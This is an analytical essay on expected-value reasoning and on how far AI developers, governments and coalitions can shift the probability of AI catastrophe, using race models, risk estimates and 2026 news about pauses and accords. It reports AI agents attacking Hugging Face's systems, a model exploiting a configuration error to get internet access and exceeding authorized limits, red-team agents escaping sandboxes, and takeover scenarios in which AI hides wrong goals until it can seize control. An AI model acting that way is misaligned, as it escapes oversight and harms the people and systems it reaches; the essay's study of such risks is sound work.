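| 3 | 13% | 8 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 1 in 840 | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 35 | 1 in 17 billion | 34 billion | 2.00 |

The expected number of Earths grows by 2% a round, so it takes 35 rounds to double. By then, everything has almost certainly disappeared. Someone who keeps playing loses everything in the second round on average.

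The risk-neutral player can't easily plan when to stop. If she plans to stop after ten rounds, stopping after eleven has a higher expected value, and the same is true of any other number. But if she follows this reasoning and never stops, she is certain to end up with nothing. If the number of rounds were limited, her best plan would be to play them all.

Zhao's argument from a long series of decisions works for bets whose outcomes add up. If an altruist accepts the same odds 10,000 times and stakes the same small amount each time, she has only about a 2% chance of ending up worse off. In Cowen's game, each round puts at risk everything won in the earlier ones and a loss ends the series, so later wins can't make up for it. Zhao's limit on the stakes of any single decision excludes such a series.

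In March 2024, Lewis Kaplan, the judge who sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud, brought up the answer in court. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) quotes a court reporter's account in which Kaplan described him as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth". Kaplan also said that Bankman-Fried had used his customers' money. Taking the money would have been wrong even if every bet he made with it had been a good one, so the conviction doesn't show whether risk neutrality about total good is correct.

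### Altruists who never needed the argument

The failure of premise 2 doesn't affect an altruist who already values total good linearly, because her reasoning doesn't use premises 2, 3 or 4. For her, the value of an option is E[W + X], which always equals E[W] + E[X], however large X is and however strongly it depends on W. She plays Cowen's game for the same reason that she funds the better vaccination programme, which is that it has the higher expected value.

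Her position is stronger than it looks from the table of rounds. The people on the second Earth would care about their lives as much as we care about ours, but the square-root altruist counts the second Earth for only 41% as much as the first, just because the first one exists. *Would you destroy a better world to save this one?*, a discussion on LessWrong, similarly reverses the choice, so that someone who declines the game is destroying the chance of a world more than twice as good to guarantee that this one survives.

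The same discussion distinguishes doubling the Earth from doubling utility, which people often confuse. Cowen's game doubles the Earth, so to accept it, a person has to think that twice as much matter and energy, arranged in the same way, is almost exactly twice as good. If the game instead doubled utility, measured from a zero point at which nothing exists, everyone who maximizes expected utility would have to accept, because of how utility is defined.

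Bankman-Fried's caveat gives even a risk-neutral person a reason to hesitate. If the two Earths were in the same universe, humanity might eventually have settled the second one anyway, in which case the copy would add less than a whole Earth's worth of value. The game's advantage is so small that she should refuse it if this overlap removes more than about 4% of the copy's value. A real offer to double the world's value would probably involve more overlap than that and much less reliable odds.

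She can't cite her good record on small bets as evidence for her view of large ones, because a square-root altruist would have made the same choices. She needs a separate argument that her valuation stays linear even when all of civilization is at stake. One candidate is that maximizing expected value does best in the long run, but Tarsney reports a general consensus that such arguments fail, partly because nobody faces an infinitely long series of independent choices. It's even harder to see how they could apply to a bet that may end the series.

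Tarsney also mentions theorems like John Harsanyi's from 1955. Roughly, if each person's preferences and the group's preferences all follow expected utility theory, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's valuation must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The sum adds no risk aversion beyond what is already in those utilities. This is a serious argument for risk neutrality about total welfare, but the theorem assumes a fixed set of people. Cowen's game determines who will ever exist, so anyone who uses the theorem to defend playing must first say how much a life is worth compared with no life at all.

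## How much can one AI developer change the chance of catastrophe?

In Cowen's game, a single player controls the whole bet, and if she declines, nothing happens to the Earth. An AI developer has much less control, because if it declines to build a dangerous system, another firm may build one anyway. The size of its bet depends on both how much would be lost in a catastrophe, such as humanity permanently losing control of AI systems, and how much the developer's choice changes the chance of one.

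Call the choice a, the alternative b and the catastrophe C. The *probability shift* of choosing a over b is

P(C | a) − P(C | b).

Both probabilities account for how rivals, governments and everyone else would respond. A negative shift means that *a* makes the catastrophe less likely. The size of the shift also depends on the alternative to which *a* is compared. For example, a firm's decision to exist rather than not might change the probability much more than its decision to release its next model now rather than a week later, which might barely change it.

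A firm's effect on the chance of catastrophe can differ from the chance that its own system causes one. Suppose a firm has a 25% chance of being the first to build a system that could cause a catastrophe, and a 10% chance of causing one if it is first. Its system then has a 2.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but closing the firm would reduce the total risk by 2.5 percentage points only if nobody took its place.

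A developer's choices can change the risk of catastrophe in four ways. Its own system may cause one. Its work may advance the *frontier*, the level of the most capable systems, and leave everyone less time to prepare. Other firms may adopt its safety methods. It may also influence the law, or what employees and customers demand of its rivals.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, rather than being fixed. That is plausible for all developers taken together, but it doesn't settle how much the risk depends on any one of them.

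### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Each team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

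Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choices.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s·e to it, so it gains ε·s·e/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

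s = μ/(e·n),

and the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(e·n), or zero if μ is at least e·n.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When teams know only their own, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so only weak teams take risks. When teams know everyone's, the best team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the next team divided by e, again up to 1. The table gives the risk of disaster when μ is 4, which makes the gap between the best and worst possible teams four times what a team gains by abandoning all precautions.

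| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 teams, e = ½ | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 5 teams, e = ½ | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more risk. The exception is in the second column at lower enmity, where five teams are slightly safer than two. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, and the winner of five is less likely to be weak than the winner of two. More information also raises the risk in every row of the table, because teams that know their rivals' capabilities have a reason to cut corners whenever the race is close. But it can lower the risk when capability matters little and enmity is low. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = ½, the risk is 42% if everyone's capability is public and 56% if each team knows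 only its own.

We can use the model to calculate how much a single team changes the probability of catastrophe. If one of the five teams with e = 1 drops out before anyone knows who is ahead, the risk falls from 20% to zero in the first column, from 33% to 20% in the second and from 45% to 39% in the third. The remaining teams then have less reason to hurry, which reduces the risk.

A leader that stays in the race but commits to being completely safe can lower or raise the risk, depending on its rivals. Armstrong and colleagues don't work out this case, but it follows from their assumptions. Suppose every team knows all the capabilities, e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. In equilibrium, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the risk is 80%. If the leader commits to a safety level of 1 and has only one rival, the rival can win with a safety level just below 0.8, so the risk falls by 60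 points to about 20%. But if it has two rivals that are level with each other, they compete until neither takes any precautions, and the risk rises by 20 points to 100%.

These percentages all follow from the model's assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues didn't estimate μ or e for any real industry. Their model also assumes that there is one winner and that precautions only slow a developer down, although careful work can make a product more useful to customers.

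### A simple replacement estimate

A rougher calculation needs only three numbers. Return to the firm with a 25% chance of being first and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is, and suppose that any rival would carry a 20% risk. The total risk is then

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20% = 17.5%.

If the firm had never existed and a rival had taken its place, the risk would be 20%. The firm's existence therefore lowers the total risk by 2.5 percentage points. In general, the change in risk is the firm's chance of being first multiplied by the difference between its risk and its replacement's.

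This estimate leaves out the other channels, which can easily change it. If the firm's presence makes its rivals hurry, and their risk rises from 20% to more than about 23.3%, the firm increases the total risk, even though its own system is half as risky. If its rivals copy its methods, and their risk falls to 18%, the firm reduces the total risk by 4 percentage points.

We can estimate the effect of a pause in the same way. Suppose a pause lowers the firm's chance of being first from 25% to 20%. If the firm does nothing useful with the time, the total risk rises by half a percentage point, because a riskier rival is more likely to be first. If it uses the time to reduce its own risk from 10% to below 7.5%, the total risk falls.

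All the inputs here are judgements. The most doubtful is the gap between the firm's 10% risk and its rivals' 20%, because it depends on the firm's opinion of its own safety relative to theirs. If the firm's risk is also 20%, the shift is zero. Four companies could each estimate that they are safer than the other three, but they can't all be right.

### How quickly do rivals catch up?

We have better evidence about how easily other firms can replace a leader. The research organisation Epoch AI combines AI models' results on more than 50 tests into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between then and June 2026, 17 other models led it, for a median of about seven weeks each. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

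These figures make leaders look more replaceable than they are, because they count models rather than firms. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 overtook it, so the same company was ahead for 194 days in a row. Epoch also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the increase is within the margin of error, so some leads were longer than they seem.

Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged the best models overall by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. That estimate counts an open model as caught up when it is not significantly worse than an earlier leader. If it has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate the gap would take almost seven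 months to close.

The real lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and companies don't always release their best models. Chinese models, open or closed, trailed American ones by four to 14 months in Epoch AI's data from 2023 onwards, with an average of seven.

These measurements are of capability, not danger, and a rival that matches a leader's test scores may be more or less careful. But the size of a firm's lead does limit how much it can delay the frontier by pausing. If a firm is seven weeks ahead and stops work for six months while its rivals continue at the same pace, it delays the frontier by at most about seven weeks.

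Public scores also bring the industry closer to the race model's public-information case, which had the highest risk in all four rows of the table. But firms still can't see everything about their rivals. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

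### What companies gave up in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The replacement estimate shows why this exception is attractive. If a firm without a lead stops, somebody else is more likely to be first, so the firm should keep going if it thinks its rivals are less careful. But every firm without a lead can reason this way, and then nobody pauses, even if they would all prefer that everyone did.

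Still, several firms paused some of their training later in the year. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. That month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

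OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on October 1 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Reuters reported at the end of September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

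On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed *pre-training*, the long first stage of building a new model, until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei presented the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

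These pauses were short compared with the gaps between competitors. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points on Epoch's index and 11 days is about 0.4. Both are much smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Epoch's range for GPT-5.5, for example, is about 10 points wide. But six weeks is close to the median time that a model spends at the top, so a firm that delayed that long could lose the lead without noticeably slowing the frontier.

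UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research at Anthropic continued during the delay, which will make up for some of the lost time, and that Amodei would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on security by January. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can check the original date or see when pre-training starts. The blog adds that Anthropic's products kept arriving on schedule, and that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October. Because a false statement to investors has legal consequences, the blog accepts that Anthropic did postpone something.

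A pause that hardly slows the frontier may still be worthwhile if the firm uses the time to reduce its own risk. During its 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News. These are real changes, although most of the information about them comes from the companies themselves. Nobody has worked out how much the changes reduced the chance of a catastrophe, so we can't say whether either firm passed the threshold in the replacement estimate.

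It is also hard to tell how rivals responded. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after OpenAI's pause began, but it must have trained the model earlier, so the release doesn't show that it was taking advantage of the pause. On the day Anthropic announced its own delay, OpenAI's leaders published an essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but Lotz reports no matching delay by OpenAI. Siegler (2026) wrote in August, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, that the frontier as a whole seemed "sort of paused", although the firms had no formal agreement. They may have been reacting to one another, to the same alarming incidents or to the prospect of government checks on new models. Only reactions to one another would count towards how much a single firm's pause changes the chance of catastrophe.

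### Setting an example

Amodei's case for Anthropic depends heavily on its influence over other firms. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a careful company can succeed and others then compete on safety. As an example, he says in the second essay that when candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

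This effect could be large. In the replacement estimate, a two-point fall in the rivals' risk added 1.5 points to the firm's contribution, more than half of what it achieved by being safer itself. But Amodei's evidence is his own recollection, and it shows that other companies took an interest, not that they became safer. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi adds that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever the company is proud of, so other companies may overestimate how much recruits care.

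thezvi's main objection is that Anthropic runs two races at once. To set an example it has to compete at the frontier, and by competing at the frontier it encourages everyone else to hurry. Whether the example is worth the extra speed depends on how good the practices are that other firms copy, and thezvi thinks that even Anthropic's best practices fall far short of what is needed.

He also argues that a company can set an example for others while in second place or tied for first. If he is right, the leading company can slow down a little without losing this influence, and the fear of falling behind is a weaker reason not to pause than it seems. If other companies listen only to the leader, a leader that paused would lose some of its influence along with its lead.

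### Raising the risk alone

A firm that holds back can reduce the risk only as far as its rivals let it. A firm that takes a dangerous step doesn't need their cooperation. To see how much this matters, drop the race model's assumption that only the first powerful AI can cause a disaster. Suppose instead that four firms all build such systems, and that each has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is

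1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34.4%.

If one firm makes its system perfectly safe, the total risk falls by 7.3 points to 27.1%, the largest reduction any firm can achieve by lowering its own risk. If the firm instead becomes reckless and its own risk rises to 50%, the total rises by 29 points to 63.6%, and with enough recklessness the firm could bring it to 100%.

The advice to a careful firm can change as well. In the replacement estimate, the firm made the world safer by competing, because its success kept a riskier rival from being first. If every firm's system is a separate danger, a firm that shuts down removes one source of risk. The greater danger from its rivals then matters little, unless its exit makes them expand or become less careful. So whether a careful firm should compete depends partly on whether the main danger comes from whoever is first or from anyone who builds a powerful enough system.

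The Hugging Face incident was a small example of how one firm can cause harm by itself. Other developers could not have prevented it by being more careful with their own systems. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. The incident was far from a catastrophe, and we can't infer the probability of one from it.

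This can also happen without recklessness. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of agents who care only about the common good, each of whom can take a step that would affect everyone. The paper shows that if each agent acts on its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because one overly optimistic agent is enough.

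Suppose five well-meaning firms each build a powerful system that is in fact dangerous, and each firm's safety test has a 10% chance of passing it. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one firm releases its system is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

A firm that understands this can correct for it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on LessWrong, accordingly argues that the curse does not apply to agents as such. The firm's decision to release matters most if the other four have held back, so it should ask what it would believe in that case. Suppose it starts out thinking that the system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each firm's test gives the right answer 90% of the time. After its own test passes, it should be 90% confident that release is safe. But if the other four firms' tests failed, the odds are 729 to 1 that release is dangerous. Real tests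 are rarely independent, and a firm seldom knows why its rivals have held back, so the right correction is usually smaller.

Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, questions the advice to conform to the group's judgement, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support it. Conforming also means losing the good that people sometimes do by acting against the group. This is a reasonable worry about whistleblowers or scientists with unpopular ideas, but it is less persuasive when an action could cause an irreversible catastrophe. AI developers also earn money and prestige by releasing systems, so their mistakes are more likely to favour release than those of the unselfish agents in the original argument.

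Rivals can't undo every attempt to reduce the risk, however. During its September pause, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites and programs use. The flaw could have let attackers run their own code. OpenAI reported it, and Brotli's developers released corrected versions. Unlike a pause, which lets rivals gain ground, these corrections protect everyone who installs them, whichever company is ahead.

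## How much can a government or a coalition change the chance of AI catastrophe?

One firm can achieve only so much by holding back, because its rivals can carry on. A government can change what those rivals do, and so can a group of firms if its members keep their promises.

In the example of four firms that each build a dangerous system, each firm had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which made the total risk 34.4%. If one firm halves its own risk, the total falls by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 15.8 points if a law makes all four firms halve theirs.

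If the law reaches only three of the four firms, the total risk is 22.8%, so the law still achieves most of the reduction. But the fourth firm may attract customers and staff from the other three, and it may hurry to use its advantage. If its own risk rises above about 23.5%, the total risk is higher than it would be without the law.

A joint pause by a coalition has a similar weakness, because it holds the frontier still only until the nearest outsider catches up. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, so an American pause would delay the frontier by about seven months if Chinese developers kept their pace. At half that pace, the delay would be about 14 months. A coalition can therefore gain more time by bringing the outsider in or slowing it down, and states have better tools than firms for both.

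### What states can do that firms can't

A state can punish a company that refuses to cooperate. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, order them to withdraw a model from the European market, and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. A developer outside Europe can escape these rules by not selling there, but it would lose a large market.

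States can also control the specialised chips that developers need to train advanced models. On November 16, 2026, the US government announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres abroad. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. In an interview that week, President Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones existed. A rule like this slows an outsider without its agreement, but it may make agreement harder to reach later.

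Chips could also help two governments check on each other. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2040*, a plan for the United States and China to slow AI development together. The plan is a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's head and a former OpenAI researcher, defended the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He argues that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. The first equipment for checking them would cost a few billion dollars and add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could see what those companies were doing.

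Audits are useful to a coalition for the same reason. A firm will more readily accept a costly precaution if it can tell that its rivals have accepted it too. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) goes further than ordinary audits and suggests that an outside body should run AI forecasting systems with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next one to 12 months if the developer carried on as planned, and a high estimate would trigger regulation before anything went wrong. However, the forecasting systems would themselves be built on frontier models, so they might share the faults they were meant to detect.

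### Estimates with and without coordination

Kokotajlo is one of the few people who have published estimates of catastrophe risk for more than one level of coordination. He told 80,000 Hours that humanity is more likely than not to lose control of AI if companies and countries keep racing. He thinks there would still be about a 15% chance of "total catastrophe" if the United States and China reached the deal he recommends. His group puts the chance of such a deal at 5% to 20%.

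If "more likely than not" means at least 50%, and both figures describe roughly the same outcome, the deal lowers the risk by at least 35 percentage points. The outcomes may differ somewhat, since a total catastrophe could also include a dictator using obedient AI systems to seize power.

These figures are judgements, although Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 exercises on the scenarios behind them, with people playing governments, companies and AI systems. Most exercises start a few months before AI takes over AI research, and they usually end with AI systems that could easily seize control if they wanted to. About ten assumed that the two governments had informally agreed to slow down, and these went much better on average, though a few still ended in disaster. The exercises are good for finding problems with a plan, but they are weak evidence about probabilities because the players'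 beliefs about AI determine most of what happens, including whether the AI systems turn out to be hostile.

Safety researchers have made similar informal guesses. One is that AI would have about a 20% chance of taking over even if a careful company led its rivals by three months, and a much smaller chance if the company had two or three years and used them well. Another is that a huge amount of fairly ordinary machine-learning research, done very well and at the right time, could reduce the chance from 50% to 5%.

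*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for stopping work on superintelligence until people can build it safely. It treats a halt as the only acceptable protection against AI systems that could permanently disempower humanity, which could plausibly lead to extinction. It is less strict about AI's other dangers, on the grounds that humanity can probably survive them.

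Forecasting panels have produced a much wider range of estimates. In a Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about AI tried to understand each other's reasons. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptical participants, mainly "superforecasters" with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.12%.

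*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, another of the institute's surveys, defines a catastrophe differently, as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. Its forecasts depend on how fast AI improves, which is one of the main things coordination could change. If AI improves rapidly, the experts attribute about two thirds of the total risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it gives societies less time to adapt.

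### How the estimates become shifts

If the risk without coordination is h and coordination removes a share q of it, the probability of catastrophe changes by −h·q. The table gives the size of this reduction, in percentage points, for h = 50% (Kokotajlo's estimate for a race), 20% (the concerned experts) and 0.12% (the sceptics). Kokotajlo's figures imply that the deal removes 70% of the risk, and cutting the risk from 50% to 5% means removing 90% of it.

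| Risk without coordination | 10% removed | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 35 | 45 |
| 20% | 2 | 14 | 18 |
| 0.12% | 0.012 | 0.084 | 0.108 |

The panels' figures already allow for some chance that governments will act, so their estimates of the risk without coordination would be a little higher than 20% and 0.12%. This hardly affects the comparison. Even a sceptic who believed a treaty would work perfectly would expect it to lower the risk by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

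Much of the disagreement about h concerns how hard it is to make powerful AI systems do what people intend. Kokotajlo thinks the hardest failures are hidden ones. A capable system with the wrong goals might behave well until it no longer needed to, so developers couldn't simply find and fix each fault, as they can with ordinary software. Forecasters in the institute's survey also disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first. On that view, governments would coordinate to some extent even without an early treaty, so the treaty would reduce the risk by less.

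The share of the risk that a government or coalition can remove depends on how much time coordination provides. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo says that a few months would probably not be enough, because developers might have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and repeat some of their work. He isn't sure that human researchers could finish the work in ten years. He thinks it is plausible that a very large number of honest AI systems, each about as good as a human expert, could finish it in a few years, so he would continue AI development up to that level and then pause.

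It also depends on what people do with the time. In one of the group's exercises, governments restricted computing power without learning what companies were using it for. Few researchers could work with advanced systems, so they learned little about making them safe. A new administration then removed the restrictions, companies rushed to build superintelligence, and the AI systems took over. Kokotajlo recalls something like this happening about twice. The governments had gained several years but removed almost none of the risk.

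These shifts are also accurate only if the deal itself causes the difference. Kokotajlo's 15% applies to futures in which two rival governments reached a difficult agreement, and governments like those might have handled AI better even without a deal. Subtracting one figure from the other would then exaggerate the deal's effect. It could instead understate the effect if governments only reach a deal after something has gone badly wrong.

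### How far coordination had come by December 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that it asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives. The statement was about being able to slow down, which is easier to agree on than slowing down. OpenAI endorsed it in similar terms, writing in a reply reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that a slower pace would be needed "at some point in the future".

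Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone cooperated. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

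In September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Nobody can take the other two alone. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea of slowing down, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), but Trump said the United States couldn't let China take the lead.

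The White House offered the one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia on September 29. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains that the companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring and hire independent auditors. A committee of each company's board would then review the results. None of these promises limits how fast a company may develop AI.

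The accord also has no formal means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), from the law firm Baker Botts, notes that the controls don't appear to apply to the wider AI industry. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

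The companies did agree on dates. After a December 3 meeting, the White House said they would hire external auditors by the end of the month and have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they would only "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai, the head of a firm that sells AI assurance services, asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm would benefit from stricter rules about who may do the work, but the question is fair, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

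The United States and China have talked more than they have agreed on limits. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two countries would hold regular talks and meet again by November. Before that meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said that Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

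A warning channel could matter a great deal if an AI system escaped and attacked computers in both countries, because each government might otherwise blame the other, but it doesn't slow AI development. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on November 19 Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders he opposed global rules that could restrain the technology, while Xi Jinping asked for coordination on safety. Kokotajlo's plan would require both governments to publish how their companies train frontier models and to accept limits on their research, and neither government has offered anything close to that.

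### How governments can raise the risk

The simplest way for a government to raise the chance of catastrophe is to join the race. It can give a national AI project more money and computing power than any firm could afford, and exempt it from rules that apply to everyone else. Its rivals then have a reason to do the same. In the race model, teams cut more corners when they think a rival's victory is nearly as bad as a disaster, and hostile states are more likely than companies to think this.

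A government that controls AI could also become a danger to its own people. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours suggested to Kokotajlo that his plan would give the American and Chinese governments a lot of power, which a president who wanted to be a dictator could abuse. He strongly disagreed, because he thinks dictatorship is most likely when one group has far better AI than everyone else, and a slow, public process lets other companies and countries catch up. But in one of his own exercises, the AI systems were safe and the US president still became a dictator and divided the world with Xi. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan had left out an obvious political outcome, a US government takeover of the AI companies. Kokotajlo's defence depends on the transparency in his plan, and a government that wanted power would have good reason to end that transparency.

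An agreement that only froze AI research could also leave the world worse off if it collapsed after ten years. If companies stopped improving their models but kept building data centres, they could restart the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, and AI development would then go faster. Kokotajlo therefore wants each side to be able to destroy the computing power the other adds after the deal, for example by building American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. He expects difficult negotiations over who gets to destroy what.

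In three or four of the exercises, most of the world agreed to shut down its data centres, but the United States, China or both kept a small secret project going with smuggled chips. Kokotajlo doubts that such a project could keep up with open projects that were still making progress, which is one of his reasons for preferring a slowdown to a complete halt.

Rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain. According to Baker Botts, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that corporations could use safety concerns to obtain regulations that keep out competitors. His agency is investigating several of the leading AI companies. Having fewer competitors might slow the race, but the remaining companies would have more power to resist the next rule.

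Delay has downsides even if nothing goes wrong. Semafor reports that people who favour faster AI development have criticised Kokotajlo's plan because they reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Whether they are right to oppose delay depends largely on how much it would lower the probability of catastrophe. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a ten-year delay postpones medical advances that would have prevented one death in ten, so that 60 million more people die. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the delay must lower its probability by 0.75 percentage points to prevent as many expected deaths. Kokotajlo's figure of 35 points is far higher. The sceptics put the entire risk at 0.12%, so on their view even a delay that eliminated it would lead to about six times as many deaths as it prevented.

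This comparison favours the sceptics by leaving out everyone who would be born later. It also counts medical advances as losses from the delay, though they might arrive anyway because Kokotajlo's plan allows AI systems as good as top human experts by the mid-2030s and the economy would still grow extremely fast.

### Which actors could move the chance by whole points?

To lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, an actor must remove a fiftieth of the risk if the risk is 50%, or a twentieth if it is 20%. If the risk is 0.12%, nobody can lower it by a full point, although a government could still raise it by that much if it behaved badly enough.

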